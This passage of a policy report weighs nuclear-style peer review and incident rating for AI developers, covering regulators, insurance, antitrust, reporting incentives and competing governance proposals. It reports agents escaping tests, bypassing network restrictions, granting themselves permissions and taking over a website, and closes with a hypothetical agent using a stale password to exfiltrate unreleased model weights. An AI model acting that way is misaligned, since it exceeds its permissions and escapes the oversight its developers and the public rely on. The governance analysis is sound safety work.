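Nuclear reviewers compare a plant with a standard that the industry has refined for decades. AI has little settled practice to turn into such a standard. Sanger (2026) notes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that AI companies say the warning systems they have built in recent years failed. In the spring of 2026, a reviewer who compared OpenAI with normal industry practice might have seen nothing wrong with running hacking tests without monitoring the models' reasoning. OpenAI's rules now forbid this for its most capable models.

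Good organisational practice changes more slowly than good technical practice. A reviewer could have asked who investigated OpenAI's security alert of 27 June, and who had the authority to stop the tests, without understanding the newest models. INPO's objectives for training, leadership and corrective action would need only modest changes for an AI company, but the technical part of the standard might need revising every few months.

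### What regulators can do

Utilities act on INPO's findings partly because the NRC can close a plant. The American government still has some power over AI companies, so Victor goes a little too far in thinking that AI's biggest problem may be that the government can no longer intervene credibly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. But the department used export controls and cited national security, so a company could not expect a good peer review to protect it from a similar order.

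The American approach is mostly voluntary. In September six companies signed an accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have a committee of its own board review its compliance by the January date. President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", but the commitments look more like self-policing because none of them provides for one company's experts to review another.

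On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. One of its officials urged companies to "welcome independent testing". But *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance creates no new duties and that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI. A company that ignored a reviewer's warning would risk prosecution only if it also broke an existing law.

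The EU's AI Office comes closest to the NRC's role. In late August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, which covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also fine the developer.

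However, the AI Office's authority inside a company is uncertain. A Commission official said that the AI Act does not apply while a company tests a model but does apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the AI Office would have no authority over a test's safeguards until they had failed, whereas the NRC inspects a nuclear plant's safeguards before anything goes wrong.

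### What insurers can do

The nuclear insurer NEIL reads INPO's reports and sells cover that a plant legally needs. No AI insurer has similar power over developers. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. That is 5 per cent of the damage California counts as a catastrophe. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

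In its registration statement, Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay even for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

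Insurers are also preparing to limit coverage of smaller risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, but National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes.

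Before agreeing to cover a customer's AI, a few specialised insurers run simulations to estimate how often it will make mistakes. This works as a kind of audit and may well improve ordinary products. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers can add the most where accidents are rare and catastrophic, because customers and courts already punish frequent small failures. Existing policies, however, mostly exclude catastrophes.

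The paper therefore proposes a law that would make the major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer like NEIL. Its author works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in such a law. The paper estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and it predicted in 2025 that a sudden liability of that size would bankrupt most AI start-ups.

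That argument no longer applies to the largest start-ups. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reported valuations of $1 trillion or more for Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026, so $20 billion would be at most 2 per cent of either company's value. An insurer that threatened to drop them would have little influence unless the law required them to have insurance.

### Competition law

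The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict their output. In September 2026, consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Altman had said that his company would not wait for one.

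Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety. One of the lawyers and economists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt that agencies can trade off competition against safety.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. They are unlikely to get it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects the leading companies want to keep competitors out. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption too, though many wanted the authorities to issue guidance or to review particular schemes in advance.

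Peer review needs much less legal protection than a joint slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing incident reports, weaknesses and defences, which resembles cybersecurity work, from discussing release dates, investment and capabilities. In 2014 the American authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. They could issue a similar statement about sharing information on AI incidents, although it would not stop private lawsuits.

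The reviewers' recommendations would raise harder cases. An engineer on loan from one developer might find weak monitoring at another and advise it to delay a launch by two months. The advice may be right, but the engineer's employer would profit from the delay. The same advice would arouse less suspicion from a reviewer employed by an independent body, who could also recommend fixing the monitoring without mentioning a date.

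A shared standard can also keep companies from doing better than it requires. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. An AI standard would be legally safer and more useful if it set a minimum and left every company free to exceed it.

### Candid findings as evidence

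An honest review creates a document that somebody may later use against the company. For example, a developer might tell its insurer that it monitors all its AI agents, and reviewers might then find machines without monitoring. If agents on those machines cause damage, the insurer could cite the review and refuse to pay. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, warns in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) that statements about governance in an insurance application can become warranties, which an insurer can use to deny a claim.

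Directors face a similar risk. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover directors' personal liability because of a safety problem reported internally under the accord. Sacks saw this as a way to attach consequences to the voluntary accord, but it could equally discourage managers from recording problems.

When an AI company sells shares to the public, the investors who buy them become possible plaintiffs too. If the company praised its safeguards in public while reviewers privately called them weak, shareholders could argue that it had misled them. INPO's members face this risk too, but nuclear safety is only one part of a large utility's business.

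Listing on a stock exchange also forces companies to be candid to some extent. A company that wants protection from shareholders' lawsuits has a reason to describe all its risks, at least in general terms. Bloomberg Law reports that Anthropic's filing discloses that models have got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they did not have. The engineers who would have to describe particular failures are the most likely to hold back.

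### Why a company might stay silent

The costs of reporting can stop companies from sharing what they learn, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five developers have each had a near miss. Any report teaches each of the five something worth 4, including the reporter, because it has to work out what went wrong. But the reporter also loses 10 to legal trouble, lost customers and staff time.

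A company that reports alone gains 4 and loses 10, for a net loss of 6. If all five companies report, each gains 4 from every report, or 20 in total, and loses 10, for a net gain of 10.

| Other companies that report | Result if this company reports | Result if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

In every row, a company does better by 6 if it stays silent. If all five companies follow their own interest, none will report and none will gain anything, although all of them would prefer that everyone report.

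Suppose the cost of 10 for reporting an event consists of 5 for fines and lawsuits, 3 for customers lost through bad publicity, and 2 for staff time. Immunity removes the 5, and confidentiality removes the 3. A legal duty to report doesn't change the cost of reporting, but it adds a penalty for not reporting. If the regulator has a one in four chance of discovering an unreported event and fines the company 32, the expected penalty is 8.

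| Rule | Cost of reporting | Company's gain from its own report, minus the cost | Expected penalty for silence | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −6 | 0 | No |
| Confidentiality | 7 | −3 | 0 | No |
| Immunity | 5 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Immunity and confidentiality | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Legal duty | 10 | −6 | 8 | Yes |

With these numbers, neither immunity nor confidentiality is enough alone. A duty to report works if the expected penalty is above 6, and immunity lowers that threshold to 1. Lawmakers could therefore avoid enormous fines by combining the duty with protection for companies that comply.

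Actual rules look weak by this measure. If the example's units are millions of dollars, a one in four chance of California's maximum fine of $1 million is an expected fine of 0.25. The Justice Department's guidance offers something like partial immunity, since prosecutors can count early detection and self-reporting in a company's favour. But that is at their discretion and doesn't protect the company from private lawsuits.

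A company can also remove so much confidential detail that its report is worth only 1 to each reader, which doesn't justify even the 2 it spends on staff time.

Companies that expect to deal with one another for years may report without any of these rules. A company that goes silent while the others report gains 6 that year, but if the others then stop sharing with it and with one another, it loses 10 in every later year. The threat of that loss deters a company only if somebody would notice its silence. INPO's reviewers visit plants and can compare each plant's records with what it reported. AI developers have no such check, and the public learned of OpenAI's wiki episode from journalists.

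### Safety culture: testimony and measurement

Most of the evidence about safety culture at AI companies is testimony. For example, Clubic reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 and warned of AI escaping human control. Such testimony can reveal a problem but not how common it is. If ten people at a company of 5,000 speak out, they may be the only ones who are worried, or the only ones willing to risk their careers. People who resign in protest are probably more critical than average, while those who stay may own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

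Written rules are easier to check than culture. California's whistleblower law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another job who finds a problem may have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mainly protect people who report illegal conduct.

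A company can have a good policy without having a good culture. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. It also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. The institute could not establish which body, if any, at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent.

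The institute's company survey included 16 questions about whistleblowing, but companies answered them rather than their staff, so the survey measures stated policies. Researchers have surveyed nuclear plant workers and compared the results with safety records. None of the leading AI developers appears to have published anything similar.

Even a short annual survey would help if every company asked its staff the same questions anonymously and published the response rate. Staff could say whether they know whom to tell about a dangerous result, whether anyone acted on the last warning they gave, and whether they have seen their company override a safety concern to meet a launch date. The nuclear surveys predicted later safety only weakly, so the answers would not be a reliable forecast.

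Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This argument is persuasive for faults that customers notice, but much less so for harm to outsiders, because OpenAI would not have lost sales over weak isolation in an internal test.

In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). A delay is better evidence of a company's priorities than a statement because the company has to give something up, but it shows what the leaders decided, not how an ordinary team handles an awkward test result.

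### What favours a transfer

Some of the conditions that helped INPO exist in AI. Victor notes that a few companies could bring most of the frontier market into a scheme. INPO had to win over dozens of utilities. A small group can meet in one room, and each member would find it harder to go unnoticed among the others. But a single refusal would also leave much more of the market outside the scheme.

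The companies also share a reputation, which gives each one a reason to help its weakest rival improve, though a somewhat weaker reason than the utilities had. Electricity customers in 1979 could not switch to a company with a better safety record, while many users of a discredited chatbot can move to a competitor the same day. A moderate accident might therefore help the competitor. Only an accident bad enough to turn the public or lawmakers against the whole industry would clearly hurt all the companies.

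Many staff want more scrutiny, and companies cannot easily replace them. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. This threat showed how much power staff have, but they used it to restore a chief executive whom the board was trying to hold to account. Peer review would give employees a way to raise technical concerns without taking sides in a fight over who runs the company.

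### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. A nuclear plant can fix a weakness after a review, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Peer reviewers would therefore have to focus on testing before release. They would also need to assess how easily users could remove the safeguards, because the developer cannot monitor models running on other people's computers.

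EU law already covers these models to some extent. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the duties to assess dangers and report serious incidents. Arab 48 also reports that the AI Office sent requests for information to Chinese companies. This is only weak evidence that the office is examining the safety of their models, because many of the requests concerned copyright and training data, and the Commission did not say which Chinese companies received them.

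Chinese developers would start with fewer published commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no published safety framework, and thought their grades largely reflected Chinese regulation. But Z.ai completed the institute's survey and had some meaningful systems for responding to incidents. Location explains only part of the pattern, since xAI in the United States and Mistral in France also received failing grades overall.

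Founders from both sides of the Cold War signed WANO's charter, so political rivalry alone need not prevent peer review. But both sides had Chernobyl as a warning, and power stations were not the main thing they competed over. American and Chinese AI developers compete directly in a technology that both governments consider vital to national security. Export controls already limit what INPO shares with WANO, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists them among the legal risks of cooperation between AI companies.

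Sharing incident reports would be easier than exchanging reviewers. In the five-company example, sending a finished report to a sixth company would take almost no extra effort, even if that company never reports anything itself. The five members might resent this, but they would still benefit if the report prevented an accident that would have damaged them all. They would have to leave out anything that could help an attacker or speed up a rival's research, which for some incidents would be most of the report.

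## Who could run an AI incident scale and a peer-review programme

Before AI companies can share incident reports and learn from them, somebody has to collect the reports, rate the incidents and choose the reviewers. From June 2026, several people and organisations proposed ways to do parts of this. Most of them focused on testing models before release and said little about who would decide how serious an incident was.

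### A consortium, a standards body or an agency

David Victor wants the big AI companies to build an oversight consortium themselves, on the model of INPO. Victor argues in the Los Angeles Times that the industry has to supply the experts, because review by people who do not know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". The consortium would start with the large companies working in the United States, then expand. Waiting would make this harder, since there may soon be more companies to persuade, in China as well as America.

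Victor's article leaves open how the consortium would be funded and what its rules would be. If the consortium copied INPO, it would fund itself through members' dues, hire or borrow reviewers, and keep its findings private. It would have no direct power over a company that refused to join.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, prefers a model from finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that oversees American brokers, who fund it. It can fine brokers and bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

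In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a similar standards body for AI. The companies would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from.

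Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

The plan is fairly detailed on testing, but only one sentence covers what happens after release, saying that companies would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities. The plan does not mention rating incidents. A review just before release would also come too late for an escape during an internal test, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

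The plan also faces a legal obstacle. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body and oversee it. Fortune also cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the AI body. Unless Congress passes a new law, the SEC, a securities regulator, could be responsible for supervising AI tests for biological weapons risks.

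In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government making the final decisions from the start. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models for testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or government-authorised private organisations could run the tests. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to promptly report safety incidents in the same four areas.

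In September Amodei added embedded evaluators to the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), these evaluators would report incidents and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a federal law. According to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. If only serious incidents must be disclosed, each company has a reason to argue that its own were minor. Such a law would therefore need a severity scale and someone other than the company to apply it.

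### An exchange for agent failures and an international registry

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, has proposed a narrower scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It would collect confidential reports of security incidents involving AI agents, look for common causes and publish advice, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Members would have 72 hours to warn customers of a credible data exposure and four business days to report an incident to the exchange. They would have 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to legal and security limits.

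More than 100 organisations belong to the alliance behind SAFE. Hugging Face, which helped to draft the proposal, has itself been affected by such an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, so SAFE would miss reports from two of the companies it most needs.

In October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international body with a registry of AI incidents. Such a registry would suit cases that cross borders, such as the wiki episode, in which an American company's agents took over a German website. Under INES, the IAEA maintains the scale and each country's officials rate their own country's events, a division of labour that could also work for AI.

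An international registry also needs governments willing to report incidents. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. The hotline would be more useful if both governments defined a serious incident the same way, and agreeing on a scale should be easier than agreeing on limits to AI development.

### The White House accord

The big American developers have so far signed something weaker than most of these plans. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length. Each company should:

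1. monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways
2. have an internal team check that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

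The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The terms that CNA reported on 3 December leave the hiring to each company, so each will probably choose and pay its own auditor. Elon Musk described the accord as "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), though that description would fit Victor's consortium better.

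Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the tech firms' accord, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On 4 October he launched a task force of four senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former SEC chairman. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

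The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Clayton has pointed to finance as an example because regulators there developed risk models with the industry. This may suggest some sympathy for Hassabis's approach, but it is only one remark.

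The accord does not provide for anyone to rate incidents. The companies could adopt a common scale at one of their regular meetings on standards, without waiting for Congress. Their auditors could then at least describe incidents in the same terms.

| Scheme | Who would run and pay for it | Who would choose the reviewers | What would happen to incidents | What would be public | If a company refuses |
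|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor's consortium | Member companies, through dues if it follows INPO | The consortium | Members would learn from them | Little, if it follows INPO | Pressure from other companies |
| Hassabis's standards body | A federally supervised body with mostly industry money | The body, working with federal agencies | Companies would help fix critical flaws after release | Companies' own descriptions of their models | Nothing at first; later, no access to the US market |
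| Amodei's agency and evaluators | A federal agency or private testers it authorises; funding left open | The government, at least for mandatory tests | Companies and embedded evaluators would report them | Serious incidents | The government could block the model |
| SAFE | An alliance of more than 100 organisations | Members would report on their own incidents | The exchange would look for common causes | Preliminary accounts and general advice | Nothing; a company can stay out |
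| White House accord | Each company | Each company, in practice | Auditors and internal teams would report problems to the board | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

### Whether one body should both learn and punish

A body that can punish companies has more power over them, but gives them less reason to be truthful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Few people will report to a voluntary scheme that sends reports straight to a regulator if they expect a fine.

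Aviation deals with this by separating regulation from confidential incident reporting. The FAA regulates airlines and pilots, but it has NASA run its confidential reporting system. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and almost taxis onto a runway where another aircraft is landing. A report to the FAA would go to the agency that can suspend the pilot's licence. NASA has no such power, guarantees anonymity and can offer some protection from penalties, so the pilot can explain how the misunderstanding happened.

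The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, also has no regulatory power. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations, and access to the findings gives them a reason to cooperate. The paper adds that regulators may avoid asking for incident reports because a large number of incidents can make the regulator look bad. An agency that does not regulate the industry has less reason to avoid asking.

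Once its tests became compulsory, Hassabis's standards body would both receive reports of near misses and decide whether models could go on sale. A developer that reported a near miss would be giving the body evidence that could count against the developer's next model. Embedded evaluators have a milder version of this problem, because engineers may be less open with a colleague whose job includes reporting incidents.

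Candour probably matters less for AI than for aviation when establishing what an agent did, because an evaluator with good access can read the agent's logs. But logs are much less useful for finding out why a team ignored an alert or why nobody felt able to stop a test, which are the things a peer reviewer most needs to know.

Promises of confidentiality also need legal protection to be reliable. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating how AI companies contained and disclosed a series of agent incidents, and that it plans to compel testimony from METR as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it does, what people frankly told METR's investigators could be used in an enforcement case. An AI version of NASA's system would need a law that kept its reports out of such cases.

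Such a law could leave liability for harm in place. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable even if they follow every safety rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Congress could keep that liability and still stop plaintiffs from using a confidential report as evidence. They would have to prove their case from logs, contracts and witnesses, as they would if the report did not exist.

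A body that only helps companies learn has the opposite weakness, because companies can ignore it. INPO privately warned Peach Bottom's owner for more than two years before the NRC shut the plant down. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said that international bodies for banking and financial crime worked because countries that did not comply faced real consequences. He said that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard".

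Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has the same worry about risk reports and audits, which he thinks any large developer could game. He says that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its own use. Amodei does not disagree with the general point. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

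Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They conclude that voluntary schemes can be useful for AI because the companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. They studied voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, and drew four lessons from each industry. From these lessons they developed five recommendations for industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators.

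The study is good evidence that such schemes can work, but not that they usually do, because the researchers chose two industries in which consortia had already been key to improving safety. The chemical industry's voluntary programme had much more mixed results. Aviation and nuclear power also have regulators that can ground an aircraft or close a plant, so their consortia never had to rely on voluntary cooperation alone.

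Separate bodies with a narrow link between them would therefore probably work best. INPO has such a link with the NRC, which hears of unreported breaches of federal rules but not of everything else in a review. An AI regulator could likewise punish a company for hiding an incident or leaving a known weakness unfixed, while the company's staff could safely explain their mistakes to a separate peer-review body.

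### Protection for the largest companies

Big companies can use safety rules to keep out small ones. AI Central argues that the White House accord describes teams, audits and committees that the leading developers already have. If Congress turned the accord into law, those developers would have nothing new to build, while a newcomer would have to pay for all three. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, who suspects the same, sits on Clayton's task force.

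Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the largest companies agreed with the White House in August on a voluntary framework for government review of new models, which the government did not publish. This had already given smaller developers a grievance, because they could not easily prepare for rules that only their bigger rivals had read.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, and thinks it would be a mistake to let Amodei's industry police itself. Karpf's objection is stronger against a joint slowdown than against peer review, because a slowdown protects whoever is ahead, while a review of how a company handles alerts does not.

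Still, Victor's consortium would start with the big companies, and they could write its standards to suit themselves. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups. But the body that decides where the frontier begins would get most of its money from the companies already there. An independent majority on the board, published standards, and a right for any developer to join on the same terms would help.

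How fees are split also matters. If an AI review body cost $110 million a year, about the same as INPO, and had ten members, an equal split would cost each of them $11 million. If members paid according to their share of spending on computing, a developer with 40 per cent of the total would pay $44 million and one with 0.5 per cent would pay $550,000. The smaller developer might well get better value for its money, because it has had fewer incidents of its own to learn from.

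### One incident from first report to follow-up

Three separate bodies could share the work. Suppose Congress has set up an incident office that rates events but, like the NTSB, which investigates crashes, has no power to punish. A separate review institute, funded by fees on all frontier developers, sends out peer reviewers and keeps their notes confidential. A regulator can fine companies and stop dangerous work. The office issues the ratings because companies would fight the institute over every finding if its reviewers also gave public grades.

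One Monday night, an AI agent that manages a developer's computers runs short of storage. It finds a password that staff left in an old file and uses it to open an account with an outside storage supplier. Then it copies a large batch of files into a folder there, including the weights of an unreleased model that is very good at hacking. Anyone with the folder's address can open it. After 40 minutes, the supplier's software detects the unusual transfer and freezes the account.

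#### First report

The supplier reports the incident to the office that night, several hours before the developer notices it. The office accepts reports from anyone, because information about AI incidents is often spread among many organisations. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives pesticide incident reporting as an example of wide coverage, since farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and government agencies all contribute reports.

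The developer must send a short notice to the office and the regulator within 24 hours of learning of the incident. The notice must list which safeguards failed, which held and what the developer does not yet know. The supplier's report makes it very risky for the developer to stay silent, which it might have been tempted to do if it alone had known.

#### Provisional rating

The developer proposes a rating, as a nuclear operator would, and the office has to approve it. Both agree that a theft of this model could lead to an accident at Level 5 or above, so they use the first column of the INES table for safety layers. The developer counts three layers: its own monitoring, the supplier's software and the encryption of the weights. Three layers would make the incident Level 1.

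The office disagrees that the monitoring counts as a layer, because nobody read the alert it raised. That leaves two layers. Nobody has checked the encryption yet, so the office assumes for now that it would have worked. On Wednesday the office publishes a rating of "at least Level 2" with its reasons and a list of open questions. By Friday the institute has sent other developers a confidential warning to look for old passwords that their agents could reach. The warning does not name the developer or the supplier.

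#### Review

Two weeks later the institute sends five reviewers to the developer. Three are permanent staff and two are engineers on loan from other AI companies. The engineers look only at passwords, alerts and access to files, and do not see how the developer trains its models.

An engineer on the night shift tells the reviewers that the team muted the alerts in the spring because about 200 a day were false alarms. Somebody had also warned a manager about the old password but never got an answer. The reviewers record this without names and discuss it with the chief executive and the board. The regulator does not get the notes, so the engineer has no reason to regret speaking.

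The reviewers also find that the agent copied the encryption key along with the weights, so anyone who downloaded the files could have decrypted them. According to the supplier's records, nobody downloaded them.

#### Final rating

The institute sends the office the technical findings but not the interviews, and eight weeks after the incident the office settles the rating.

| Safeguard | Developer's proposal | Provisional rating | Final rating |
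|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent's access | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Developer's monitoring | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Supplier's software | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Encryption of the weights | Counts | Assumed to count | Does not count |
| Layers remaining | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Level | 1 | At least 2 | 3 |

The office explains that the rating rose because investigators learned more, not because the incident had become worse. The muted alerts are a sign of poor safety culture, which could normally add a level, but a near miss cannot go above Level 3. If a stranger had downloaded the weights, the office would also have had to rate the theft and any harm that followed.

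#### Follow-up

WANO returns to a nuclear plant after about two years, but an AI company may have replaced most of its systems by then, so two of the reviewers come back after six months. At three in the morning they move a dummy file to an outside account, and an engineer on duty stops the transfer within four minutes.

The other main recommendation was to store encryption keys separately from the weights. The developer has done this on three of its five computing clusters. The institute gives it 60 more days to finish. If it misses that deadline, the institute will tell the regulator, which could then ban agents from the other two clusters. The developer finishes a week early, and the office adds the completion date to the public record of the incident.
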